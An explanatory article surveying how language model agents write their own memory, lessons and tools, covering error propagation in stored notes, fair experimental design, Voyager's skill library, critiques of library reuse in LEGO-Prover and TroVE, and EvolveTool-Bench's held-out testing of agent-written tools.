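# Memory and tools that language model agents write for themselves: stability and debugging

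## What a language model agent can write while it runs

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other software. At each step, the model receives a text describing the task and everything that has happened so far, and it produces an action, such as a shell command, a click on a web page or a request to an outside service. The software carries out the action, appends the result to the text and passes the text back to the model. This repeats until the task ends. The text the model sees at a given step is called its context, which has a maximum length. The software around the model (prompts, tools, memory handling and the loop itself) is called the scaffold, or harness.

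Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces from a given text. These weights stay fixed at runtime, while the agent does tasks. Whatever the agent finds out during a task is therefore held only in its context, and the next task begins with a new context. Every session of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, starts this way, according to the company's *How Claude remembers your project*. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant that explores the same directories again every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. An agent can also lose some information within one long task. When the context fills up, many scaffolds replace it with a summary so that the run can continue, which is called compaction, and the model no longer sees what the summary leaves out.

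The way around this is to keep a store outside the model, usually files or a database, and have the scaffold put text from it back into the context later. People can fill the store in advance and bar the agent from changing it, in which case the agent works with a fixed scaffold, or they can let the agent fill it.

### What goes into the store

The least processed record an agent can keep is a trajectory, which contains the actions, observations and outcome of one task. On a later task, the scaffold can place a similar old trajectory in the context as an example. In a fixed scaffold, a developer picks a few good worked examples by hand. An agent's own trajectories are more plentiful and closer to its actual work than these examples, but they are long, and some record bad work.

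A lesson is a rule, summary or strategy that the model infers from trajectories and stores as text. In an example from Du, a user corrects the date format three times, and the agent can replace the three episodes with one line about the preferred format. The fixed counterpart of a lesson is an instruction file written by someone who knows the project. Lessons take up little room, but each one generalizes beyond the evidence behind it. Rewriting trajectories or older lessons into new lessons is called consolidation, and *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes every consolidation step as a rewrite that loses information.

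Agents also write tools, which are programs they can call later, and skills, which are stored procedures for a kind of task, written as instructions, code or both. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts six different things that the literature calls skills. They include learned adapters, which are additional weights and so not something an agent writes at runtime in the sense used here. An advantage of code over a lesson is that someone can run it and test the output. Developers have usually tested the tools in a fixed scaffold this way, whereas an agent may save a program after seeing it work once.

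Finally, an agent may edit its own scaffold, including its prompts, its memory handling, and even the control loop. A bad edit to the loop can affect every later task, whereas a bad lesson does harm only on the tasks where the agent retrieves it.

Most of this research is new. Li's survey covers 124 papers up to the end of May 2026, of which 103 date from 2026, 19 from 2025 and two from 2023.

### Memory and skills in current products

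Commercial coding agents already write some of their own memory and tools, according to their developers' documentation from 2026. At the start of a session, Claude Code reads from CLAUDE.md, which holds project instructions written by people, and from its "auto memory", a folder of notes that Claude writes on build commands, debugging and the user's preferences. Auto memory is on by default. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the folder's index file, whichever comes first, enter the context at the start, and the agent opens the other notes when it needs them. Anthropic also supports skill folders, each with an instruction file called SKILL.md. People write many of these, but one command has the agent get a project's app running from a clean environment, then save the installation commands, settings and launch script that worked as a skill for later agents.

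OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar division. OpenAI's *Customization* recommends keeping standing project rules in a file called AGENTS.md, and suggests that users who correct the agent also ask it to add the correction to that file. A file that looks like human instructions may therefore contain a good deal of agent-written text. Codex also has a separate memory feature, which is off by default according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Once a user enables it, Codex waits until earlier conversations have been idle for a while, then turns them into local memory files in the background. Users can choose one model to extract memories from single conversations and another to consolidate them across conversations.

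GitHub's Copilot stores each fact about a code repository with citations to the code that supports it. It checks those citations against the current branch before using the fact, and deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. Copilot checks at the time of use because a convention it saw in one branch may change later, or the branch may never become part of the main code (GitHub, 2026). The feature became the default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers in March, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). In the VS Code editor, the agent can also vote down an outdated memory and store a corrected one, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*.

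### The loop in symbols

Let $x_t$ be the agent's $t$-th task. The store consists of $E$, the trajectories the agent has kept unchanged, and $L$, everything it has inferred or built from them (lessons, tools, skills). One turn of the loop has four steps.

$$c_t = R(E_{t-1}, L_{t-1}, x_t) \quad \text{(retrieve)}$$

$$\tau_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t, c_t) \quad \text{(act)}$$

$$E_t = E_{t-1} \cup \{\tau_t\} \quad \text{(add the trajectory)}$$

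$$L_t = U(L_{t-1}, E_t) \quad \text{(update the lessons)}$$

The retrieval rule $R$ selects the stored text $c_t$ that goes into the context. $\pi_\theta$ is the agent, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The sign $\sim$ means that the trajectory $\tau_t$ is a random draw, since the same agent can do the same task differently twice. The updater $U$ is typically a language model prompted to extract or revise lessons. Du writes a similar cycle for single steps, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write one for whole tasks in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*.

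The weights $\theta$ have no index $t$ because they never change. All the learning is in $E$ and $L$. With a fixed scaffold, $L_t = L_0$ for every task, and people wrote $L_0$. With no memory, $c_t$ is empty. If the agent can edit its scaffold, $R$ and $U$ also vary with $t$, which makes the system much harder to reason about. Some systems discard the trajectory $\tau_t$ after the update, so $L_t$ depends only on the old lessons and the latest trajectory.

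The loop has two feedback paths. The agent uses old lessons as input when it writes new ones, and the text it retrieves shapes the trajectory that it then uses as evidence for the next update.

### Where an error can enter

Errors can enter an agent's memory and tools when it writes an update. Zhao and colleagues reviewed agents' updates by hand and classified the mistakes. In ALFWorld, a household simulation where the agent moves around a house by text commands, Qwen3.5-27B misidentified the cause of failure in 46.5% of the reviewed updates to its text memory. In 41.3%, it treated as helpful an action that had contributed to the failure (one update can contain both mistakes). Among updates to the harness, the stronger model GPT-5.6 Sol misidentified the cause less often than Qwen3.5-27B (31.0% versus 38.6%). The set-up was deliberately harsh. The agents learned only from failed attempts,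 on tasks that the same model had already failed three times, and they weren't told whether an attempt had succeeded. An agent that also learns from its successes may well do better.

Rewriting a sound lesson can make it wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "go back before a new search", which became "always go back from a results page". The rewrite left out the condition that the agent is about to start a new search.

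An agent can retrieve the wrong part of its memory store even when everything in the store is correct. Du points out that a user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but a search by similarity of wording returns whichever sentence most resembles the question. The system doesn't report the miss, and the answer is only slightly worse.

Even after retrieving an entry, the agent can ignore it or apply it where it does not belong. Anthropic warns that Claude treats its memory files as context rather than as enforced configuration, and that it may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. A developer who needs a guarantee has to put the rule into settings or scripts that the software applies regardless of what the model decides. Even when Zhao and colleagues kept only the entries they had verified by hand, final scores on new tasks were no better than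 with no stored experience in four of five configurations. Much of the verified material was too closely tied to the steps of the task it came from.

An error can also arise when no step was faulty. If a service changes its interface, a stored record of how to call it becomes wrong even though the record hasn't changed.

Any error that stays in the store can carry over to later tasks, because the store is part of their input. Error propagation occurs when a stored error causes further errors on retrieval. In error reproduction, which is worse, the stored error shapes a new trajectory, and the model infers the same error again from that trajectory. Drift is the gradual departure of the store, or of behaviour based on it, from what is correct or intended.

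### A wrong note about an API

Du mentions an agent that wrongly concludes that an API always returns errors when called with a certain parameter. An API is an interface that one program uses to request something from another.

On task 1, an agent has to download sales figures. It requests them as CSV and gets an error because its access token has just expired. The server's message, which is in $\tau_1$, includes this cause. The scaffold renews the token automatically. The agent then asks for JSON instead, and the request succeeds. The updater compares the two attempts and writes into $L_1$: "The sales API fails on CSV requests. Use JSON."

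On task 2, the agent retrieves the note, requests JSON and succeeds. Given this successful trajectory, the updater rewrites the note more firmly: "Confirmed: CSV is broken. Always request JSON and convert it."

The success confirmed nothing. A JSON request works equally well whether CSV is broken or not:

$$P(\text{JSON works} \mid \text{CSV broken}) = P(\text{JSON works} \mid \text{CSV fine})$$

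By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses should not change their relative probabilities. Only a CSV request could distinguish the hypotheses, and the note makes the agent less likely to send one, so the error can remain even after a hundred successful tasks.

Then on task 9 the figures include account numbers with leading zeros, and the agent's conversion script drops the zeros. The output file looks normal. A person who investigates finds the script and the note that led to it, which is marked as confirmed. To trace the note back to the expired token, they need $\tau_1$ and a record linking the note to $\tau_1$. A stored item's provenance is a record of the evidence and the operation it came from. MemTrace, which a later section covers, addresses the problem of tracing a failure back through provenance.

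Du's survey describes a partial safeguard, which is to make the agent cite specific episodes for every lesson it writes. In this case, the citation would have led to a single failure containing a token error, and a careful reader would probably have noticed the error. But the cited episodes may be unrepresentative, and someone still has to read them.

### The arithmetic of repeated rewriting

Suppose that each rewrite keeps any given detail with probability $p$, independently of the other rewrites, and that a lost detail never returns. After $n$ rewrites the detail survives with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.98$ and $n = 50$:

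$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.364$$

So about 36% of the details remain after 50 rewrites, even though each rewrite keeps 98% of them. Half are gone after about 34 rewrites. At $p = 0.95$, only about 8% would survive all 50. Some lessons are safe only together with their condition, such as "do this, but only on the test server". If the lesson and its condition are lost independently, the probability that both survive 50 rewrites at $p = 0.98$ is about 13%.

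This calculation is an illustration, and 0.98 is not a measured retention rate for any actual model. The calculation leaves out new trajectories that restore a lost detail and invented details that make matters worse. It also treats all details alike, though they probably differ. Du imagines an assistant with 50 interactions a day that loses the instruction never to call the production database directly after its history is summarized three times in a week. With $p = 0.98$, that instruction would survive three summaries 94% of the time. The loss Du describes would be likely only if $p$ were much lower for something the user said only once. Du's point is that summaries tend to drop rare details whether or not they matter.

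Keeping $E$ changes the picture, because the updater can return to the original record instead of working from its own last summary.

### What a fair experiment needs

An agent that solves 60% of its tasks with a memory might have solved 60% without one. A test of memory therefore needs at least a no-memory baseline, in which the same agent does the same tasks with nothing carried over from earlier ones. Other factors must also match. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) holds the model, tools, tasks, random seeds and budget constant across its conditions. It also includes a condition with the memory software in place but only a neutral starting memory. On four models, the software alone made no measurable difference, so any further gain could be attributed to what the agent had learned.

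The test tasks must be held out, meaning that the agent did not see them when it wrote the tool or lesson. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents wrote lessons about tasks they had failed, then solved some of those tasks on a retry. On held-out tasks, the same lessons rarely gave a lasting improvement and sometimes lowered the score, so the retries alone would have made the lessons look successful. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) builds memory on one set of 200 ALFWorld tasks and tests it on a separate set of 402. *ManimAgent* (2026), in which an agent makes short animations from sections of scientific papers, splits its tasks by paper, so that sections of one paper cannot appear in both sets.

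The store should also be frozen during the test, so the agent can read from it but not write to it, as in *EvoDisco* (2026). If the agent keeps writing, it learns from the test tasks, and its score depends on their order. One frozen test at the end is not enough to detect drift, because a store that helped at first and then decayed can end with the same score as one that never helped. *ManimAgent* addresses this by freezing several snapshots as the memory grows and testing each one, along with an empty memory, on the same 33 tasks.

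To show that content an agent writes for itself beats a fixed scaffold, an experiment also needs to run the same agent with instructions or tools that people wrote, because comparing against an empty store is a much weaker test.

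## Voyager: a growing library of programs in Minecraft

Voyager is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs, and it keeps the ones that work to call later. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presented it as the first language model agent to keep learning in the game without human intervention, and Voyager made self-written tool libraries well known. Minecraft sets no fixed goal, but it suits this approach because players need simpler tools to get the materials for better ones. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, so a program that makes a stone pickaxe will probably be useful again.

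The agent ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and used the cheaper GPT-3.5 for simpler jobs. Both models have long been superseded, so Voyager's scores are out of date. The comparisons of the agent with and without its library are of more lasting interest.

### One turn of the cycle

First, GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt contains an overall aim (to discover as many diverse things as possible), the agent's inventory and surroundings, and the tasks the agent has completed or failed. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid tasks that are too hard for the agent's current resources and skills. In a desert, for example, collecting sand or cactus makes more sense than looking for iron.

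Suppose the task is to craft a stone shovel. GPT-3.5 writes a rough suggestion for how to do it. The scaffold turns this suggestion and feedback from the game into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. It then fetches the five stored programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. GPT-4's prompt contains these programs and some basic human-written commands, such as one for mining a block. It also includes an instruction to keep the function generic, because later functions will build on it. GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript program.

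The scaffold runs the program and collects feedback from the game and any errors from the interpreter. The game may report that the agent can't make a stick because it needs two more planks. The interpreter returns an error message if the code itself fails, as it did when GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft. The scaffold adds all of this to the prompt for the next attempt. In the shovel example, GPT-4 then added a check for planks.

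A program can run without errors and still not do the task. The agent invents its own tasks, so nobody could write a success test for each one in advance. Wang and colleagues therefore used a second instance of GPT-4 as a judge. The judge uses the task and the agent's state to decide whether the agent has succeeded, and suggests a correction if it hasn't. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it asks for another task. After a success, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and the scaffold stores the program under that description's embedding.

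In the notation of the previous section, the agent chooses $x_t$ itself, and $L_t$ is the set of stored programs. The store receives the code that actually ran, so no detail is lost in a summary. Most of the risk comes from mistakes by the judge. Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to recognize spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. Rejecting a success like this wastes time, but accepting a program that doesn't work would put it into the library, where later programs could call it. Even a correct verdict is based on a single run. EvolveTool-Bench, the subject of the next section, tests stored tools on other inputs.

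### Results with and without the library

No language model agent of the time worked in Minecraft without changes, so Wang and colleagues adapted three general-purpose ones to compare with Voyager. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on earlier mistakes, and AutoGPT breaks a goal into subgoals. In 160 prompting iterations, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the comparison agents, and travelled 2.3 times as far. The table gives the average number of iterations each agent took to reach each level of tools, and the number of successful runs out of three.

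| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never (0/3) | never (0/3) | never (0/3) | never (0/3) |
| Reflexion | never (0/3) | never (0/3) | never (0/3) | never (0/3) |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3/3) | 94 (3/3) | 135 (3/3) | never (0/3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 (3/3) | 9 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) | never (0/3) |
| Voyager | 6 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |

The paper's most striking figure is that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, in 6 iterations rather than 92. But Voyager without the library took only 7, so the library explains very little of that speed-up. Voyager reached iron tools in 21 iterations with the library and 29 without it, a difference within the variation between runs. The library's advantage at the diamond level comes from one successful run.

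A second test gives better evidence that the library helps. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and set it four tasks it had not done before: make a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword and a compass, and fill a bucket with lava. All 12 runs succeeded within the limit of 50 iterations with the library, compared with 11 without it. The library therefore mostly saved time, cutting the average number of iterations by 22% to 47%, depending on the task. It also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, which failed all 12 runs on its own but succeeded in 4 with Voyager's library.

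The Voyager paper also reports results from removing or replacing components one at a time in the original exploration test. Without the skill library, the agent tended to stop finding new items later in the run. Without the judge, it found 73% fewer items, the largest loss from removing any kind of feedback. Replacing the proposed tasks with random ones cut the count by 93%.

The 73% figure is hard to interpret as a fact about the library, because the judge's verdict determines both which programs are stored and when the agent moves on to the next task. An agent without the judge may abandon unfinished tasks or repeat finished ones, which would lower the count even with a perfect library.

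### Two other designs from 2023

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, had GPT-4 write tools for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call. GPT-4 wrote a Python function from three worked examples, then turned three more examples into test calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the function along with these calls, which showed it how to turn a question into a function call. With the tool, its score rose from 18.9% to 100% on scheduling meetings, and from 66.4% to 79.7% on puzzles about the order of five objects, where GPT-4 scored 88.8% without a tool. When a test failed, GPT-4 could rewrite the test call but not the function, and error messages led it to correct a mistake in only 2 of 60 trials. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the tools instead, it failed all five attempts on each of three harder task types, mainly because its functions were not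 general enough and might work only on the examples it had seen.

*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) separates making a tool from deciding how to use it. ChatGPT first writes a general function for the type of problem, without using the question's specific numbers. A second prompt asks it to apply that function to the question, and if the code fails, the model revises it using the error message. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this reached 59.7%, against 57.2% when a single prompt covered both steps and 53.9% for ordinary program writing with the same error correction. On a dataset the authors built to require new tools, the separation did not help (63.8% against 64.5% for the single prompt, both without hints). These scores don't measure reuse, because CREATOR writes a new tool for each question. A separate test used 100 groups of three questions that share a method. Applying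 a tool made for one question to the others in its group raised accuracy from 63.0% to 78.3%. The test favoured reuse, because the questions were designed so that one tool would fit all three, and the authors carried over only correct tools.

### Why reuse matters

Whether a tool saves money depends on how often the agent uses it. Let $c$ be the price of a call to the cheap model and $C = 15c$ the price of a call to the expensive one, and suppose that making a tool takes ten expensive calls. (The ten is an assumption for illustration.) For $n$ problems, the tool is cheaper than asking the expensive model every time if

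$$nc + 10C < nC, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > \frac{10C}{C - c} = \frac{150}{14} \approx 10.7$$

The tool saves money overall from the eleventh problem onward. Over 240 problems, the total cost is about 11% of the cost of using the expensive model throughout. A tool that the agent uses only once costs about ten times as much as asking the expensive model. Cai and colleagues guaranteed reuse in their experiments by applying each tool to 240 test problems of one type, but an agent that faces varied tasks may not reuse its tools.

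Reuse is also the usual explanation for why a library would improve accuracy. Two systems for mathematics made it possible to test this explanation. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes an agent that writes formal proofs for Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The agent has a prover, which works on the problems, and an evolver, which proves and reworks lemmas (smaller statements that can serve as steps in a larger proof) and adds them to a shared library. The paper reported that this growing library raised the pass rate on miniF2F, a collection of Olympiad-level problems. The other system, TroVE, builds a library of Python functions while it works through the MATH benchmark.

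### Counting reuse in LEGO-Prover and TroVE

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched LEGO-Prover's solutions for the lemmas it had stored. They counted a lemma as reused once if it appeared in two solutions and twice if it appeared in three. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas LEGO-Prover had learned, 1,233 were in the prover's input in successful attempts, according to its published logs, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. To allow for edited copies, the researchers also searched for lemma names alone and found six lemmas reused once and none reused twice.

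TroVE was run again because its logs were not public. Its final libraries held 15 functions, and only two of these were reused in correct solutions, three times in total across 3,201 questions. One checks whether a number is prime and the other whether it is a perfect square.

If reuse was this rare, something else must have produced the gains. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggested that LEGO-Prover's gains came from self-correction, since the evolver retries lemmas that Isabelle has rejected. When they gave each problem its own database, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another, the system solved only one problem fewer, though the test was small, with 12 problems and two trials. They attributed TroVE's gains to majority voting. TroVE generates 15 solutions per question, five of them using the library, and picks the most common answer. A version that had no access to the library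 but still generated 15 solutions did better on three of the four subjects tested, significantly so on two.

LEGO-Prover's authors had already anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that many of the lemmas could not be reused directly but were very helpful as reference examples. A count of exact copies would miss that. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, therefore measured how closely a lemma $\ell$ resembles part of a solution $s$:

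$$d(\ell, s) = \frac{\text{fewest words of } \ell \text{ to delete or replace so that the rest occurs in order in } s}{\text{number of words in } \ell}$$

The measure is 0 if all the lemma's words occur in the solution in the same order, and 1 if none do. Extra words in the solution don't raise the measure, because a lemma is normally only one piece of a proof.

Lemmas written by the same model for the same kind of problem will resemble its solutions even if the prover never uses them, so the comparison group was lemmas from the library that the prover had not seen. The lemmas it had seen were closer to at least one solution, which is evidence that the prover drew on them. But the difference between the groups disappeared when a lemma had to be close to two different solutions. It seems that the prover could use a lemma, but the lemmas were too specific to help with a second problem.

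### Comparing at equal cost

The 2025 paper also compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method, Draft-Sketch-Prove, which prompts the model to turn an informal proof directly into a formal one. Earlier comparisons gave both methods the same number of attempts, but one LEGO-Prover attempt uses about six times as much computation with GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, largely because the evolver runs in parallel. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved when they had equal attempts and when they had equal computation.

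| Model and share of miniF2F test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover's advantage disappears when compute is equal. The GPT-4o scores are then within the variation between runs, and the o3-mini result comes from a tenth of the test set, so neither is strong evidence that the library does harm, but they remove the evidence that it helps. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) reached the same conclusion about TroVE. In the original comparison, the model without a toolbox scored 12% and TroVE scored 22%. When given 15 samples per question, as TroVE is, the model without a toolbox scored 24%.

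It is unclear how far this extends beyond mathematics. After looking through MATH by hand, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its questions are too varied for a function library, and that standard Python libraries already cover what the questions have in common. They also suspected that the bottleneck is writing general lemmas, in which case a library written by people might help where one written by the model doesn't. SkillsBench, covered in a later section, compares instructions written by people with those written by models.

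Voyager fares better on both counts. In Minecraft, making a stone tool is a step towards making an iron one. In the new-world test, the versions with and without the library had the same limit on iterations, so extra attempts can't explain the time saved. The comparison is not perfectly matched, since retrieved programs make each prompt longer and retrieval takes additional calls to GPT-3.5. The size of the saving is also uncertain, with only three runs per task.

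### Reuse in newer agents

Papers from 2026 report much more reuse, although they measure different things. *Skill-Pro* (2026) defines the reuse rate within a domain as the share of stored items that the agent has used at least once. With $M$ for the set of stored items, this is

$$\text{reuse rate} = \frac{|\{u \in M : \text{used}(u) \geq 1\}|}{|M|}$$

*LAGO* (2026) counts how many of the components that carry out an agent's subtasks came from the library instead of being newly created. The two measures can give opposite impressions. An agent that has 100 stored programs and calls the same one on every task scores 1% on the first and 100% on the second.

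By its own measure, LAGO took between 78.8% and 86.4% of these components from its library. The paper cautions that this measures retrieval and does not establish that the retrieved content helped. In *SkillAny* (2026), an agent using GPT-4.1 called stored skills in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the website. This is clearly more than the handful of cases in LEGO-Prover, but it does not establish that the skills helped either. Li cites a benchmark of sequential tasks in which agents used skills often but benefited little.

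Coding agents don't always reuse their own work, even when they know about it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) follows agents through chains of related programming tasks, where each new requirement lists functions the agent wrote earlier. Reuse of those functions fell by 8 to 24 points between the second task and the last, in every combination of model and harness. The agents still found the functions at the end of the chain, so a failure to look for them can't explain the drop. As the tasks progressed, more chains contained a second implementation of something the agent had already written.

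The most detailed count of skill reuse comes from *SEAR* (2026), in which agents write control programs for simulated robots and pass on a library of skills and notes to their successors. Over the first half of one series of tasks, Anthropic's Opus reused 202 different skills in 660 imports, while the other models reused between 26 and 126. The most-used tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses, and most of what a library held was never used. A few skills also carried over to a different simulator, where 12 of them, mostly routines for controlled movement and grasping, appeared in 52% of Opus's programs. *SEAR* estimates that individual skills of this kind yield gains of 17 to 36 points.

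*SEAR* also compares agents with and without a library, and the library's effect changed over the series. For the model Kimi-k3, the library lowered results by 26 points over the first seven steps but raised them by 24 to 35 points from step 28 on.

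## EvolveTool-Bench: checking the tools an agent leaves behind

Reusing a program helps an agent only if the program also works on the next input. Voyager stored a program after one successful run. EvolveTool-Bench, a benchmark that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy published in 2026, scores an agent on a series of tasks, then separately tests its saved tools on inputs the agent never encountered.

### A session of eleven tasks

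The benchmark has nine sessions of 11 tasks each. The agent starts each session with a library of tools that the benchmark provides and can add its own. Every task has a fixed role.

| Role | Tasks per session | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Introduce the starting tools (ungraded) |
| Gap | 2 | Require something the library can't do yet |
| Variant | 2 | Require a similar capability on different data |
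| Compose | 1 | Require several capabilities together |
| Regress | 1 | Return to an earlier capability |
| Adversarial | 2 | Present difficult or unusual inputs |

In the first session, a gap task requires a decoder for a binary format, which stores records as raw bytes instead of readable text. The agent can reuse the decoder in four later tasks.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy ran five versions of the agent three times each, all on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. One version had only the starting tools. Another, called One-Shot, wrote each new tool in a single attempt. The other three borrowed from published systems. The CREATOR-style version decided what to build before writing it, the ToolMaker-style version diagnosed and rewrote faulty tools, and the EvoSkill-style version proposed strategies in ordinary language.

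Programs graded the answers. The researchers excluded tasks that had no reliable grading program yet, rather than give credit for answers that merely looked plausible. That left eight sessions, with 51 graded tasks in each pass.

Task completion hardly differed between the versions. The agent completed 33.7% of the graded tasks with only the starting tools, and the five versions ranged from 28.7% (CREATOR-style) to 35.8% (One-Shot). That 7.1-point difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A single task is worth about two points in a pass, so small differences mean little.

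### Testing the saved tools

The original runs had not saved the tools' source code, so Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated those runs for the three versions that write code and kept every tool. They then ran each tool on 10 to 22 unseen inputs (median 11). About half of the inputs were ordinary and the rest were adversarial.

| Version | Tools saved | Average correctness | Tools with no correct answers |
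|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | 119 | 0.000 | 119 (100%) |
| ToolMaker-style | 19 | 0.000 | 19 (100%) |
| CREATOR-style | 84 | 0.049 | 77 (91.7%) |
| Total | 222 | 0.018 | 215 (96.8%) |

Bad luck can't explain this many zeros. If the inputs were a random sample, a tool that gave correct answers for a fifth of all inputs would get all 11 wrong with probability

$$0.8^{11} \approx 0.086$$

There is good evidence that the tests were possible to pass. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy wrote them before any of the tools existed, and their own hand-written programs passed all 16 test suites. While checking this, they found two impossible test entries and fixed them, which changed no tool's score. Haiku's CREATOR-style version also passed a suite. It wrote a tool for checking records against a schema (a description of the fields a record should have), and the tool was correct on every unseen input in all three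 runs.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy describe the faulty tools as executing cleanly, which is only partly true. On average, the tools ran without crashing on about half of the adversarial inputs. A tool can also avoid crashing by hiding its errors. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy published some tools from a separate pilot with Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model. One of them, a base64 decoder, returns empty data whenever decoding fails. Another is meant to calculate a CRC32 checksum, a number used to detect damaged data, but returns −1 if its input has the wrong type. A later program could mistake that value for a checksum. The checksum function never crashed on the adversarial inputs, and it scored zero for correctness.

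The checksum function also suggests that a zero may not mean a tool is broken. A correct CRC32 implementation would fail if the tests supplied text where it takes bytes, or if they required a whole decoded record, of which the checksum is only one part. Some of the 215 tools may be useful helper functions, or may work with a different input format. The hand-written programs don't rule this out, because their authors knew what format the tests used. Even so, an agent that later called such a tool the way the tests did would get a wrong answer.

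### How a faulty decoder passes its task

A simplified format shows how a tool can fit one input and fail on others. Suppose a file stores each word as a length followed by its letters. The first task supplies a file containing "cat" and "dog":

`3 c a t 3 d o g`

1. The agent notices that each word takes up four positions. It writes a tool that cuts the file into blocks of four and drops the first item in each block.
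2. The tool returns "cat" and "dog". The grading program accepts the answer, and the scaffold saves the tool.
3. A later task has a file containing "sun" and "sky". The agent reuses the tool and succeeds again.
4. An unseen file contains "horse" and "ox", stored as `5 h o r s e 2 o x`. The tool cuts it into `5 h o r`, `s e 2 o` and `x`, and returns "hor", "e2o" and an empty string.

The tool never reads the lengths, so it fails on any file with a word longer than three letters, or with a shorter word anywhere but at the end. It gives no error message, because a program can cut any file into blocks of four. Both successful tasks fit the right rule and the wrong one equally well.

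In the real experiment, the CREATOR-style version saved a tool called `decode_arise_binary_records` during the first session. The agent passed half of the session's graded tasks, and the one time it reused the decoder, it completed the task. The tool scored 0.78 out of 1 on an automatic measure of code quality. On the 12 unseen inputs, it produced no correct answers, though it ran without crashing on half of them.

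The Sonnet pilot produced a similar case with a much higher task score. The agent wrote a decoder for the same format and a file of tests for it. The decoder scored 0.50 on those tests and zero on the 12 unseen inputs, yet task completion for the session was 0.95. The agent reused the decoder in only two tasks, completing one and failing the other, so much of the 0.95 probably came from work that didn't depend on the decoder.

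A bad tool may do no visible harm while the agent can solve tasks without it or while the inputs stay similar. It becomes more dangerous when the agent relies on it over better evidence. *ToolSmith* (2026) describes search agents that answer questions about images using both basic and generated tools. Some errors occurred when an agent got the right result from a basic tool, then accepted a wrong one from a generated tool. Generated tools also prevented errors by making the agent identify the person or object in an image before searching for facts about it. On benchmarks similar to those used to develop them, generated tools accounted for 27% of all tool calls.

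### Three warning signs

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy suggest that developers repeat these checks before each release of an agent and watch for three signs of trouble.

In the first, which they call silent rot, task completion stays high, but the held-out correctness of a capability that the agent reuses falls between releases. But a check for falling scores would have missed most of the Haiku tools, because they scored zero from the start. So developers would also need to set a minimum score that a tool must reach before the agent can reuse it.

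The second is the reuse trap, in which the agent calls its saved tools more often but a smaller share of those calls occur in successful tasks. For example, if 6 of 10 calls occur in successful tasks in one release and 8 of 20 in the next, the number of such calls rises but their share falls from 60% to 40%. This comparison is informative only if the tasks stay the same. In the Haiku pilot, about two-thirds of reuse calls occurred in failed tasks, but the rate was similar for the version that had only the starting tools, so difficult tasks probably explain part of that rate.

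The third is a regression, where the agent passes a gap task but later fails the regress task for the same capability. This helps developers find the release that introduced the problem. A single failure may be chance, so it makes sense to repeat the task before blaming a change in the library.

Recording the information for these checks adds little overhead, but writing the held-out tests is harder. In the benchmark, people knew in advance which capabilities the tasks would require. An agent in ordinary use may write a tool that nobody anticipated, and someone then has to work out what the tool should do before testing it.

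### How far the Haiku result extends

The 96.8% figure comes from one small model and tasks in two areas, data transformation and numerical work. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy left out tasks that involve APIs because the grading programs for those tasks were incomplete. The library reset after each session, so no tool had to last beyond 11 tasks. An agent that keeps its library for months has more chances both to reuse a faulty tool and to find and repair it.

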